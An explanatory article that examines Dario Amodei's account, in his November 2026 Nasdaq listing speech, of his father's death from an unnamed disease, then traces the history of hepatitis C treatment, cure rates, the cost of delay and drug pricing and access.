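# Dario Amodei's story of his father's death in his Nasdaq speech

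## What Amodei said at the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026

On 19 November 2026, the day shares in the AI company Anthropic began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an audience at the Nasdaq stock exchange in New York that he and his sister Daniela had lost their father to a disease that became treatable a few years later. He used the loss as an example of how long medical progress takes to reach patients, according to Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* (2026). He also explained why he believed AI could help scientists develop the next treatment sooner.

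Anthropic makes the chatbot Claude and the AI models behind it. Dario Amodei, who is 43, has a doctorate in biophysics from Princeton and went on to apply machine learning to biomedical data at Stanford's medical school. According to ABC News' *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?* (2026), he later worked at Google Brain, Google's former AI laboratory, and then at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, where he was vice president of research and helped lead work on the models GPT-2 and GPT-3.

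Daniela Amodei, 39, is Dario Amodei's younger sister and Anthropic's president. She oversees safety and much of the company's commercial strategy and daily management. She previously worked for the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, according to *Daniela Amodei & the Brother She Chose for a Cofounder* (Singh, 2026). The siblings and several colleagues left OpenAI in December 2020 after disagreeing with its leadership over how to build AI, and they launched Anthropic four weeks later, according to *Five things to know about Anthropic* (AFP, 2026). Anthropic has seven founders.

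The speech marked Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The offering comprised 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81.3 billion. *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (CBS News, 2026) compares this with the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, reported that the company had a market value of $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day's trading. ABC News noted that, before the final price was known, each founder, including Amodei, expected to sell shares worth about $250 million and keep a stake worth more than $17 billion.

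### The father passage and what surrounded it

Anthropic released Amodei's remarks after the debut, TechCrunch published a transcript, and *The Guardian* covered the ceremony live. Accounts differ slightly on when he spoke. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026) places the safety pledge after trading began. Singh's *At Anthropic’s $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father* (2026) places the story about his father shortly before the opening bell. The earlier time is more likely, because at 10:15 that morning CBS News was still describing the shares as about to trade and already had a quotation from Amodei at an event that day ("The goal is to make the whole industry better"). If so, he knew the offer price when he spoke but not the price at which the shares would trade. Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open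 in record Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that the first trade was at $111.50, 34 percent above the offer price.

Amodei told the story of his father in the medical part of the speech. He described researchers working on protein folding (how a protein takes its shape), drug design, cancer genetics and the administration of clinical trials. He claimed that Claude could help them do their research in a fraction of the time they would have needed a few years earlier. He hoped that sufficiently powerful AI, working alongside people, could bring a century of scientific and medical progress in a decade. But he cautioned, "At this point, all we have are early results." He added that experiments and clinical trials would still take time, although AI could speed them up substantially.

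After this caveat, Open Magazine reports the death of Amodei's father, then the hope Amodei expressed for other families in the future. The magazine paraphrases this passage, so only the substance is certainly Amodei's. The same article warns that faster research does not automatically produce an approved treatment or a cure. That warning is broadly consistent with what Amodei said about trials, but it is the magazine's own and not a quotation from him.

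In both Open Magazine's account and Singh's, the story leads into the case for faster research and gives Amodei's reason for caring about speed. A death a few years before a treatment arrives is good evidence that a few years can matter to a family. For the claim that AI can save those years, which the story doesn't support, Amodei relied on early results from researchers who use Claude.

In *After Anthropic's IPO, Daniela Amodei is now the world's 15th richest woman*, Hinchliffe (2026) describes the speech as moving from curing disease and advancing science to economic growth, and then to existential risks and how to stop them. EconoTimes, which drew on the TechCrunch transcript, lists the dangers Amodei named as misuse by individuals or nation-states, economic disruption and loss of control. He also promised to pace AI, his word for limiting how fast Anthropic trains and releases stronger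 systems so that safety work can keep up. He said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure."

The order of the speech is harder to establish, because the reporters arranged their accounts differently. Hinchliffe's list starts with disease and ends with risk. Open Magazine quotes the promise about pacing first and covers medicine later, but news articles often put the most newsworthy statement at the top, wherever it came in the speech. If Hinchliffe's list follows the order of the speech, Amodei told the story of his father in the first part, before he discussed the dangers. This inference rests only on a one-sentence summary.

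Neither Hinchliffe nor EconoTimes mentions Amodei's father. Both accounts are brief, and one is mainly about Daniela Amodei, so the omission reveals little about how long Dario Amodei spent on the story. But a reader of either would have thought the speech was about benefits and risks and contained no family history.

### The name and the 95 percent

Singh's article, published on the day of the listing, opens by naming the father, Riccardo, and reporting that the chances of curing his disease rose to roughly 95 percent a few years after he died. Open Magazine's paraphrase of the loss includes neither detail. Singh attributes the figure to Amodei but does not say he gave it in the speech. In the article's account of the ceremony, which cites *The Guardian*, Amodei speaks only of a treatment that came too late and of how AI might help find the next one.

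Both details come from older material. Big Technology's profile *The Making of Dario Amodei* names Riccardo, dates his death to 2006 and describes a breakthrough that took the illness from "50% fatal to 95% curable" within four years. The more precise interval of "three or four years" is Amodei's own estimate, which Singh credits to an interview with Alex Kantrowitz for the *Big Technology Podcast*. The story had also reached the business press by August 2025, when *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported Amodei "getting emotional about father's death".

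Most likely, Amodei used neither the name nor the percentage at the Nasdaq, and reporters added them to their accounts of the speech from these interviews. Paraphrases don't quite prove this, because a reporter can leave out a name or a number. It would be safer to check the transcript before quoting the 95 percent as part of the speech.

In Open Magazine's paraphrase, a treatment became available after the father died, which a listener could easily take to mean that there had been none before. In the Big Technology profile, half of patients already survived the illness, and the breakthrough made the odds much better. Both versions describe a man who died a few years too early.

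Amodei also gave CNBC an interview that day. Huamani quotes him as saying in it that the pull between safety and progress was one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company". He compared Anthropic's policy to driving at 90 miles an hour when 200 is possible. Singh reads the story as giving shareholders and patients the same test, which is how much of those three or four years Anthropic can help a scientist save. Amodei set no such measure in the remarks that Singh reports.

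### Daniela Amodei's speech

Daniela Amodei also gave a speech at the Nasdaq. Hinchliffe contrasted it with her brother's in *Fortune*, writing that "Daniela got more personal". This description is surprising because Dario was the one who had talked about their father's death.

The examples in the article show what Hinchliffe meant. Daniela talked about people and businesses whose time Claude had saved, including a school principal in Brazil and a Massachusetts company, founded in 1852, that makes police badges. She called Anthropic's culture "weird". She also explained the business reasons for the listing and for Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. She said a large part of the reason for going public was "to have more people invested in building AI well".

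She then told viewers who were uneasy about AI, or unsure what it would mean for them, that the technology needed "not your trust, not your use, but your voice." There was reason to expect such viewers, since Constantin reported that a group of scientists had signed a statement the day before calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Daniela told the viewers that people could now build intelligence, that everyone had a say in what they built with it, and that "the end of the story isn't written yet."

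Daniela's speech was personal in its choice of examples and in the way she spoke to her audience, but nothing Hinchliffe quotes or describes from it concerns the Amodei family, including their father. That is only weak evidence that Daniela left him out, because Hinchliffe's summary of Dario's speech omits him too, and Dario certainly spoke about him. The coverage does establish that Dario told the story on behalf of both of them, as a loss he and his sister shared.

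## What is known of Riccardo Amodei's illness, and how the story has been told

Riccardo Amodei was an Italian leather craftsman who settled in California with his American wife, Elena Engel, and raised Dario and Daniela in San Francisco. He died in 2006 after a long illness. The family has said little publicly about the illness, and almost everything on record comes from one interview Dario gave in July 2025.

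### Riccardo's life

Riccardo's parents moved from Trentino, in northern Italy, to farm reclaimed land in the Maremma, a coastal district of southern Tuscany. He was born on their farm between the towns of Massa Marittima and Follonica, according to *Dalla bottega in Maremma ai vertici della Silicon Valley* (Bianchini, 2026). In the 1970s he opened a leather workshop in the old center of Massa Marittima. He then met Engel, a young woman from Chicago whose family had a tradition of civic activism, and they married and moved to California. There she ran renovation and construction projects for libraries in Berkeley and San Francisco, according to Big Technology's profile of Dario.

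Six days after Anthropic's listing, Italian media reported the discovery of Riccardo's baptism record, which supports part of this account (Martini, 2026, *Anthropic ha le sue radici a Follonica*). Zazoom's *Ritrovato l’atto di battesimo del 1950 che svela la storia italiana* (2026) dates the record to 1950 and places the parish in the province of Grosseto, which includes both towns. If he was baptized soon after birth, as was usual in Catholic Italy, Riccardo was about 56 when he died.

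A spring 2025 Bloomberg Businessweek profile of Dario describes the family as working class and says Riccardo grew up an orphan. Bianchini mentions Riccardo's parents' farm but not their deaths. The two accounts are compatible if he lost his parents early, though neither says when they died.

The magazine also reports that "chronic health issues" forced Riccardo to give up leatherwork when Dario was a child. It does not say whether those problems came from the disease that killed him. If they did, Riccardo was probably ill for a decade or more, since Dario was born in 1983. That would fit Dario's description of his father as "ill for a long time".

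Unlike the other sources, Bloomberg Businessweek says that Riccardo died when Dario was a teenager, which would mean 2003 at the latest. Dario says his father died in 2006, when Dario was 22 or 23, and connects the death with his first months as a doctoral student at Princeton, when he was working on cosmology. The magazine's chronology places his move to Princeton after he finished his undergraduate degree in 2006. He is unlikely to misremember by three years when his father died relative to that move, so the magazine is almost certainly wrong. Its description would fit Daniela, who was about 19 in 2006, but there is no evidence that the magazine confused the two.

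### The tellings side by side

Dario's fullest account is his conversation with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz on the *Big Technology Podcast*, which The Singju Post (2025) transcribed. Kantrowitz had published his profile the day before, drawing on the same conversation and on more than two dozen interviews with Dario and people around him. *Fortune* published Lichtenberg's article two days after the podcast, disclosing that it had used generative AI for the first draft and that an editor had checked the facts. The article's figures match the transcript, but it retells the interview, so it isn't independent confirmation of what Dario said.

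In June 2026 Emily Chang interviewed both siblings for Bloomberg's program *The Circuit*. Bloomberg released a shorter program, *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), and a week later an extended interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). In both, Chang mentions that Dario's father was a leather craftsman and his mother worked in libraries, and asks how that shaped him. He answers that he was interested in math, science fiction and understanding the universe, and does not mention either parent. His answers are almost word for word the same, so these are two edits of one conversation. He may have had many reasons for not bringing up his father's death on camera, and the omission is not evidence about whether the earlier story was accurate.

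Dario wrote about disease again that August, in posts on X. Constantin (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, quotes him as writing that talk of AI curing cancer had become a cliché and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer." In the quoted posts, he discusses public trust in AI companies and does not mention his father.

The table compares these accounts with the Nasdaq speech.

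| Date | Source | Year of death | Description of the disease | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Bloomberg Businessweek | Dario's teens | "Chronic health issues"; cause of death not given | None |
| 29 July 2025 | Kantrowitz's profile in Big Technology | 2006 | "Rare illness" | "50% fatal to 95% curable" within four years |
| 30 July 2025 | Podcast interview, transcript in The Singju Post | 2006 | Dario agrees that it was "largely incurable" | Cure rate from 50% to roughly 95% in "maybe three or four years" |
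| 1 August 2025 | Lichtenberg in *Fortune* | 2006 | "An illness" | Cure rate from 50% to roughly 95%, three or four years later |
| 10 and 17 June 2026 | Bloomberg's *The Circuit*, answer about his parents | Not given | None | None |
| 19 June 2026 | Bianchini | 2006 | "Malattia rara" (rare disease) | No percentages; curable a very few years later |
| 15 August 2026 | Posts on X, as Constantin quotes them | Not given | None | None |
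| 19 November 2026 | Nasdaq speech, in Singh's account | Not given | A disease whose treatment came too late | None in the account of the ceremony |

Dario gave all the percentages in a single spoken answer, from memory, 19 years after his father's death. He did not name a study, drug or patient group. The later articles add no evidence for the figures, and some change his meaning.

### From 50 to roughly 95 percent

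Dario told Kantrowitz that the cure rate for his father's disease "went from 50% to roughly 95%". A cure rate is the share of treated patients whose disease the treatment eliminates. The profile's phrase, "50% fatal to 95% curable", compares a death rate with a cure rate.

If 100 patients are treated at a cure rate of 50 percent, treatment eliminates the disease in 50 and fails in the other 50. The number who die of the disease may be well below 50, because some patients whose treatment fails may live with it for years and die of something else, or respond to a second treatment. At a cure rate of 95 percent, treatment fails in five patients, so on Dario's figures failures fell by 90 percent. The profile's figures do not allow this comparison, because they measure deaths at the start and cures at the end.

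The mistake is easy to make with 50 percent, because a writer who assumes that every patient who isn't cured dies can turn "50% cured" into "50% fatal" without changing the figure. If Dario had said 40 percent, the profile would have had to say 60 percent fatal, and the switch would have been easier to notice.

Neither version gives Riccardo's own chances of survival. A cure rate is an average over treated patients, and it is unclear from the accounts whether he received the standard treatment, how far his disease had advanced or whether an earlier treatment had failed. Jade Wang, who dated Dario in the early 2010s, told Kantrowitz that faster progress would have been "the difference between his father most likely dying and most likely living", which suggests that Riccardo's chance of survival before the breakthrough was below 50%. She may have been speaking loosely, or she may have known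 something about his condition that the average doesn't reflect. She probably heard the story from Dario, since the events happened before their relationship.

The phrase "largely incurable" is harder to reconcile with the 50 percent cure rate, because a disease that doctors cure in half of treated patients is not largely incurable in the ordinary sense. Kantrowitz introduced the phrase, saying that he might have it wrong but had heard that the illness was largely incurable when Riccardo had it. Dario answered "Yes". Kantrowitz then said that advances had made it "much more manageable today", which does not necessarily mean curable. Dario agreed again and gave the two cure rates.

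Both statements could be true if they describe different times. Riccardo was ill for many years, and the cure rate may have been much lower when he became ill than when he died. The disease may also have been incurable in his case. Dario offered neither explanation, and a "yes" in conversation may mean only that the question is broadly right. The figures are better evidence of what he believes, because he volunteered them and they are more specific. But they are still a son's recollection, and nobody can check them against medical records or published trials without a named disease.

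The Nasdaq version, as Singh reports it, is closer to "largely incurable", because it includes no earlier cure rate.

The dates also became firmer in the retelling. Dario said "maybe three or four years", which would put the improvement in about 2009 or 2010. Lichtenberg leaves out the "maybe", and Kantrowitz writes that a new breakthrough came within four years. Dario's reference to "someone who worked on the cure" suggests a single discovery, but he also described a rate that rose over several years, which could have involved more than one treatment. His estimate can still be tested, because if it is right, the disease had a cure rate of roughly 95 percent by about 2010.

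Dario also misspoke when he objected to being called a doomer, saying that his father "died because of cures that could have happened a few years later". The profile changes "later" to "earlier" in square brackets. That is clearly what he meant, because he had said moments before that an earlier discovery would have saved more people.

### Which disease it was

Dario did not name the disease in his conversation with Kantrowitz. He called it "this disease" and "the disease that he had", and Kantrowitz did not ask what it was. The profile, *Fortune* and Bianchini do not name it either.

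In August 2026 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr reported that Dario had said his father's illness was hepatitis C, a viral infection of the liver. 36Kr is a weak source for a private medical fact about an American family, so the claim needs to be confirmed in Dario's own words. His posts on X from that month might confirm it, but the ones Constantin quotes mention only cancer, as an example of what AI companies promise.

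The suggestion of hepatitis C is plausible because the disease can last for decades, which would fit a long illness, and its cure rate later rose by about as much as Dario described. But anyone who knew the history of hepatitis C treatment could have guessed the disease from his two percentages. The match is therefore weak evidence for the report, which may itself have been based on those percentages.

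Kantrowitz called the illness rare, which counts against hepatitis C, a common infection that affects tens of millions of people worldwide. He had spoken to Dario and to many people who knew him, so his description deserves some weight. But "rare" is his own word, and neither he nor Dario uses it when they discuss Riccardo in the interview. Bianchini also calls the disease rare, but she was writing almost a year after the profile and may have taken the description from it.

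Dario doesn't name the disease in the interview or the quoted posts, so the identification as hepatitis C is unconfirmed. The history of hepatitis C can show whether a cure rate could rise as he described, but it can't establish what Riccardo died of.

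## How a cure rate of about half rose to about 95 percent: the case of hepatitis C

Hepatitis C may or may not have been Riccardo Amodei's disease, but its cure rate rose from about half to about 95 percent. Researchers published results at nearly every stage, from the discovery of the virus in 1989 to the drugs doctors prescribe now.

### What the virus does and what counts as a cure

The hepatitis C virus spreads through infected blood, mostly through unsafe injections, shared needles and unscreened transfusions. About 30 percent of infected people clear it within six months without treatment, and the other 70 percent develop a chronic infection, according to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Hepatitis C* (2026). Chronic infection usually causes no symptoms for decades while it slowly scars the liver. Severe scarring, or cirrhosis, can lead to liver failure and liver cancer.

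Drugs can eliminate the hepatitis C virus for good because it keeps its genes as RNA, a short-lived relative of DNA, and must keep copying them to survive. If a treatment stops the copying for long enough, the infection dies out. HIV, by contrast, inserts a copy of its genes into the DNA of long-lived cells, so a patient who stops taking HIV drugs almost always relapses.

Doctors check for a cure by testing the blood for viral RNA weeks after the last dose. A patient with no detectable virus at that point has a sustained virologic response. Doctors wait because the virus can become undetectable during treatment and then return. Trials in the 2000s tested patients 24 weeks after treatment, while most later trials tested them at 12 weeks. Results at the two times agree in nearly all patients.

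A patient can pass this test and still die of liver disease, because eliminating the virus does not reverse all the damage it has done.

### Interferon and the cure rate of about half

The first treatment was interferon, a protein the body makes to raise its defenses against viruses in general. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it for hepatitis C in 1991. In two trials published in 1998, with a total of 1,744 previously untreated patients, interferon alone cured 6 percent of patients after 24 weeks of treatment and 16 percent after 48 weeks. Adding ribavirin, an antiviral drug that had proved ineffective against hepatitis C on its own, raised those rates to 33 and 41 percent, according to the review *Evolution of Interferon-Based Therapy for Chronic Hepatitis C*.

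Chemists then attached interferon to a polymer that slows its removal from the body. Patients could inject the new version, peginterferon, once a week instead of three times. In 2001 Michael Manns and colleagues published a trial that randomly assigned 1,530 patients to one of three treatments, all including ribavirin. A higher dose of peginterferon cured 54 percent, while a lower dose and ordinary interferon each cured 47 percent. The following year Michael Fried and colleagues tested a second brand of peginterferon in a trial of 1,121 patients. Combined with ribavirin, it cured 56 percent, compared with 44 percent for ordinary interferon and ribavirin.

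These averages combine very different cure rates for different strains of the virus, or genotypes. In the 2001 trial the best treatment cured 42 percent of patients with genotype 1 and 82 percent of those with genotypes 2 and 3, according to *Current status and future directions in the management of chronic hepatitis C*. A trial's overall cure rate therefore depended heavily on which genotypes its patients had. *Efficacy and Tolerability of Peginterferon α-2a and Peginterferon α-2b, Both plus Ribavirin*, which pooled several randomized trials, found overall rates of only 46.7 and 42.4 percent for the two brands. Its rates for each genotype imply that close to nine in ten of these patients had the strains that were harder to cure.

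Trials can also overstate cure rates by selecting healthier patients, but that effect was small here. *Effectiveness of treatment with pegylated interferon and ribavirin in an unselected population* followed 432 Danish patients in ordinary care and found cure rates of 44 percent for genotype 1 and 72 percent for genotypes 2 and 3. The combined rate was about 63 percent because about two thirds of the patients had genotype 2 or 3. In the United States, where roughly three quarters of patients have genotype 1, the same rates would average about 51 percent. So "50 percent" is a fair description of American treatment in the mid-2000s, though few patients had exactly those odds.

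The treatment was also hard to complete. In Virahep-C, an American trial of 401 patients with genotype 1, patients injected themselves with interferon every week and took ribavirin every day. They stopped after 24 weeks if the virus was still detectable and otherwise continued until week 48, as outlined in *Hepatitis C Virus Diversity and Evolution in the Full Open-Reading Frame*. Interferon commonly caused fever, exhaustion and depression, and ribavirin caused anemia. The treatment cured 52 percent of white patients and 28 percent of Black patients, according to the main results, published in 2006. Later research traced much of this gap to a common genetic difference that affects how people respond to interferon.

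### Drugs that block the virus's own proteins

A direct-acting antiviral blocks one of the virus's own proteins and doesn't depend on the patient's immune response. Three proteins became the main targets. The virus makes most of its proteins as one long chain, which an enzyme called a protease cuts into working parts. A second enzyme, the polymerase, copies the viral RNA. The virus also needs the third protein, NS5A, which is not an enzyme, to copy its RNA and assemble new particles.

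The first two of these drugs, telaprevir and boceprevir, block the protease. The FDA approved them in May 2011 for genotype 1 only. Doctors had to add them to peginterferon and ribavirin because the virus mutates quickly and soon became resistant to either new drug alone.

The telaprevir trial, ADVANCE, enrolled 1,088 previously untreated patients, all of whom received peginterferon and ribavirin. The cure rate was 75 percent in the group that also took telaprevir for the first 12 weeks, 69 percent in the group that took it for the first 8 weeks, and 44 percent in the control group, which took a placebo. In the boceprevir trial, SPRINT-2, which had 1,097 patients, the cure rates were 63 and 66 percent in the two boceprevir groups and 38 percent in the control group. The treatment already had many side effects, and the new drugs added to them. These included more anemia with both drugs and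 severe rashes with telaprevir.

Sofosbuvir, which the FDA approved on 6 December 2013, targets the polymerase. It resembles a building block of RNA, so the polymerase adds it to a growing copy, which then stops growing. A virus can mutate to resist it, but the mutation makes the virus much worse at copying itself. WHO says the FDA first approved an interferon-free treatment in November 2013, which is a few days too early. That month, the FDA approved simeprevir, another hepatitis C drug, but for use with interferon.

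Two of the trials behind the approval gave very different results. In NEUTRINO, 327 patients, nearly all with genotype 1 or 4, took sofosbuvir with peginterferon and ribavirin for 12 weeks, and 90 percent were free of the virus 12 weeks after treatment ended. FISSION compared sofosbuvir and ribavirin with peginterferon and ribavirin in 499 patients with genotypes 2 and 3. Both treatments cured 67 percent. In genotype 3, the new treatment cured slightly fewer patients, 56 percent against 63 percent, but it took half as long and required no injections.

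The cure rate passed 95 percent in genotype 1 when researchers combined sofosbuvir with ledipasvir, which blocks NS5A. A virus can survive this combination only if it resists both drugs, which have different targets. The ION-1 trial gave the combination to 865 previously untreated patients for 12 or 24 weeks, with or without ribavirin. Cure rates in the four groups ranged from 97 to 99 percent. The simplest treatment, one pill a day for 12 weeks, worked as well as any of the others. The FDA approved the combination in October 2014.

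| Results published | Treatment | Patients in trial | Cure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Interferon alone, 48 weeks | 1,744 in two trials | 16% |
| 1998 | Interferon and ribavirin, 48 weeks | Same two trials | 41% |
| 2001 | Peginterferon alfa-2b (higher dose) and ribavirin | 1,530 | 54%; 42% in genotype 1 |
| 2002 | Peginterferon alfa-2a and ribavirin | 1,121 | 56%; 46% in genotype 1 |
| 2011 | Boceprevir, peginterferon and ribavirin | 1,097, all genotype 1 | 63% and 66% |
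| 2011 | Telaprevir for 12 weeks, peginterferon and ribavirin | 1,088, all genotype 1 | 75% |
| 2013 | Sofosbuvir, peginterferon and ribavirin | 327, mostly genotype 1 | 90% |
| 2014 | Sofosbuvir and ledipasvir, 12 weeks | 865, nearly all genotype 1 | 99% |

NEUTRINO and ION-1 had no group on an older treatment, so their investigators compared the results with a cure rate of 60 percent they had estimated from earlier trials. This is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison, but a difference of 30 points or more is too large for patient selection to explain. Doctors have since cured millions of people with such combinations, and WHO still puts the cure rate above 95 percent.

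The improvement came later for patients with genotype 3. Their first combination pill with a cure rate of about 95 percent was sofosbuvir with velpatasvir, which the FDA approved in June 2016.

### Twenty-five years from virus to cure

Between May 2011 and October 2014, the cure rate in genotype 1 rose from under half of patients to nearly all, though the research behind that rise took much longer.

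| Year | Step | Years since the discovery of the virus |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Scientists at the company Chiron identify the virus | 0 |
| 1996 | Two teams publish the three-dimensional structure of the protease | 7 |
| 1999 | A German team gets viral RNA to copy itself in laboratory cells | 10 |
| 2003 | A protease inhibitor sharply lowers virus levels in patients | 14 |
| 2005 | Three teams grow the complete virus in cells | 16 |
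| 2007 | Chemists at the company Pharmasset make sofosbuvir | 18 |
| 2011 | The FDA approves boceprevir and telaprevir | 22 |
| 2013 | The FDA approves sofosbuvir | 24 |
| 2014 | The FDA approves sofosbuvir with ledipasvir | 25 |

For the first ten years, researchers knew the virus's genetic sequence but could not grow it in the laboratory, and chimpanzees were the only animals they could reliably infect. They could make single viral proteins in bacteria, and they used this method to work out the structure of the protease. They could also test whether a chemical blocked the isolated enzyme, but they had no practical way to find out whether the chemical would stop the virus inside a human liver cell.

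Volker Lohmann, Ralf Bartenschlager and colleagues solved most of this problem in 1999. They replaced the genes for the virus's outer parts with a gene for resistance to an antibiotic, then put this shortened RNA into human liver cancer cells and added the antibiotic. Only cells in which the RNA kept copying itself survived. Drug companies could now test large numbers of compounds on these cells to see which stopped the copying.

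Researchers first tested the idea in patients four years later, with a protease inhibitor code-named BILN 2061. It cut the amount of virus in the blood at least a hundredfold within two days. Its developer abandoned the drug after it damaged the hearts of monkeys. Telaprevir, which works in the same way, took another eight years to reach pharmacies.

In 2005 three teams got the complete virus to infect cells and produce new virus, using an unusually vigorous strain from a Japanese patient. Researchers could then study how the virus enters and leaves cells. This major advance came too late to affect the design of telaprevir, which was already in human trials. The 1999 system mattered more for the first drugs.

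Sofosbuvir took only about six years to go from the laboratory to approval, partly because hepatitis C trials are quick. Patients took the drug for 12 weeks, and a blood test 12 weeks later showed whether it had worked. In a disease without such a test, investigators may have to follow patients for years to see who survives. The developers also had a proven laboratory test and a known target, and regulators had accepted sustained virologic response as the measure of success. Earlier researchers had spent almost two decades establishing all this.

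The cure for hepatitis C came from many people, not the single "someone who worked on the cure" whom Dario Amodei mentioned to Big Technology. The 2020 Nobel Prize in medicine went to Harvey Alter, Michael Houghton and Charles Rice for discovering the virus and showing that it causes the disease, and did not cover the drugs. Getting the cure a few years sooner would have required faster work at several stages, by people in different institutions who often could not start until others had finished.

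### What a patient who died in 2006 could have received

A hepatitis C patient in 2006 could have received peginterferon and ribavirin, which cured roughly 40 to 50 percent of patients with genotype 1 and 70 to 80 percent of those with genotype 2 or 3. The Danish study found that patients were more likely to be cured if they didn't have cirrhosis, were 45 or younger, or completed the treatment without changes. Patients whose livers had begun to fail usually could not take interferon at all, because it could make them worse. Their main hope was a transplant, but the virus almost always infected the new liver too.

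Some patients could also have joined a trial. Telaprevir entered its larger trials in 2006, but patients still had to take it with interferon, so it offered little to anyone too ill for the standard treatment.

Dario's "three or four years" would mean 2009 or 2010, which doesn't fit hepatitis C. The standard treatment in 2010 was the same as in 2006. The first improvement came in 2011, about five years after 2006, and raised the cure rate in genotype 1 to about 75 percent. Cure rates above 95 percent came in 2014, after eight years. Even a volunteer in the first small trials of sofosbuvir without interferon would have had to survive until about the end of 2010.

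The figure of three or four years does match how long the rise took, from 2011 to 2014. Dario could have confused how long the improvement took with how soon it began, but there is no evidence that he did. The mismatch could equally mean that his father had a different disease.

### Why "50 percent fatal" does not describe hepatitis C

The "50% fatal" figure in Big Technology would be far too high for hepatitis C. Of 100 people who catch the virus, about 30 clear it and 70 develop a chronic infection. According to WHO, 15 to 30 percent of people with chronic infection develop cirrhosis within 20 years. That is about 11 to 21 of the original 100. Many people with cirrhosis live for years or die of something else.

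The yearly death toll also suggests that the disease progresses slowly. WHO estimates that 47 million people have chronic hepatitis C and that about 239,000 died of it in 2024, or about one death for every 200 infected people. The lifetime risk of death is much higher because the damage builds up over decades, but it is still well below half for most patients.

The phrase is closer to the truth for patients in the last stage of the disease. In a European study of 384 people with cirrhosis from hepatitis C, published in 1997, 91 percent were alive after five years. Among those who developed a serious complication, such as internal bleeding or fluid in the abdomen, about half survived another five years. A family who met the disease at that stage could reasonably have heard that the odds were even. But those would have been the odds of surviving with a failing liver, while peginterferon's 50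 percent cure rate came from patients who were mostly much healthier.

### The cost of a year's delay

A simple calculation shows how the loss from a few years' delay adds up across many families. Suppose doctors treat N patients a year. At a cure rate of 0.50 they cure 0.50N of them, and at 0.95 they cure 0.95N. Each year by which the better treatment arrives sooner therefore produces

0.95N − 0.50N = 0.45N

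additional cures. If N is 100,000, that is 45,000 people a year, or 180,000 over four years.

In hepatitis C, most of those 180,000 people would not have died because of the delay. They would have stayed infected, and those still alive when the new drugs arrived could have taken them. The 45,000 patients who missed a cure in the final year of the delay would have waited one year for the new treatment, those from the year before two years, and so on up to four. If one in 200 infected people dies of the disease each year, as in the WHO figures, about 2,200 of the 180,000 would have died while waiting. People who seek treatment are often sicker than average, and at a death rate of 3 percent a year, about 13,000 would have died.

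If the disease killed within a year, nearly all of the 180,000 would die. So the same 0.45N can represent very different losses, depending on how quickly the disease kills. Delay can still harm patients with a slow disease, because they are ill for longer and may develop cirrhosis that a later cure won't fully reverse.

The size of the gain also depends on the treatment already available. After telaprevir raised the cure rate in genotype 1 to 0.75, a further year's delay in reaching 0.95 meant 0.20N fewer cures instead of 0.45N. Patients who could not take interferon gained almost the full 0.95, because the old treatment had offered them nothing.

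The formula also requires N to stay the same. If an easier treatment doubles the number of patients, cures rise from 0.50N to 1.90N, a gain of 1.40N. If a high price halves the number, the new treatment cures 0.475N, slightly fewer than the old one did. The new treatment produces more cures than the old one only if the number of patients who take it is more than about 53 percent of the original number.

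### After approval: price and access

More patients were treated after 2013, but far fewer than could have been, because the drugs were so expensive. In the United States, Gilead, which had bought Pharmasset, charged $84,000 for a 12-week course of sofosbuvir, or $1,000 a pill, and $94,500 for the combination with ledipasvir. Insurers negotiated discounts, but many states still limited treatment under Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. A 2015 survey found that about three quarters of the states with known rules paid for sofosbuvir only if the patient already had advanced liver scarring or cirrhosis.

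A US Senate committee investigated the price and reported in December 2015 that Medicaid had spent more than $1.3 billion on sofosbuvir in 2014, before rebates. This paid to treat fewer than 2.4 percent of enrollees with hepatitis C.

Access came up again in the replies to Dario's August 2026 posts about curing cancer. According to Constantin, an OpenAI employee wrote that the pharmaceutical industry constantly delivers advances but is still among the least trusted industries. She expected people to judge AI companies on pricing and access as well as results. Sofosbuvir fits her argument, since it was one of the most effective new drugs in decades and its price led to a Senate investigation.

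Prices fell much faster in poorer countries. In 2014 Gilead agreed to let Indian manufacturers make generic versions for 91 developing countries. A full course now costs less than $50 in many low- and middle-income countries, according to WHO, although the drugs remain expensive in many richer countries.

Even so, most people with hepatitis C have not received direct-acting antivirals. WHO's *Efforts to eliminate hepatitis delivers gains but more action needed* (2026) reports that 20 percent of people with hepatitis C have been treated since 2015. The fact sheet gives the underlying numbers but wrongly describes the 20 percent as a share of people with a diagnosis. About 68 million people had the infection at some time between 2015 and 2024. Of these, 24 million had been diagnosed and 13 million received the drugs, which is about a fifth of everyone infected and more than half of those diagnosed.

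About 11 million people have been diagnosed with hepatitis C but not treated, and price is one likely reason. Another 44 million never learned that they were infected, so a cheaper drug alone would not have helped them. These estimates are uncertain, and WHO's range for the total number infected is 46 million to 103 million. But the undiagnosed group is so much larger that lack of testing is almost certainly the bigger obstacle to treatment worldwide.

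Deaths have fallen slowly as a result. WHO's *Global Hepatitis Report 2026* (2026) estimates that hepatitis C killed 240,000 people in 2024, only 12 percent fewer than in 2015. The target for 2030 is a 65 percent reduction. New infections fell by just 8 percent. A cure had existed for about ten years by 2024, but it had not reached the places where most of the people who died that year lived.

Egypt, which had one of the highest infection rates in the world, moved much faster. It negotiated a price of about $900 a course with Gilead in 2014 and later bought cheaper versions from local manufacturers. Between October 2018 and April 2019 it tested nearly 50 million people and offered free treatment to those infected.

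## How the loss led him from physics to biology, and from biology to AI

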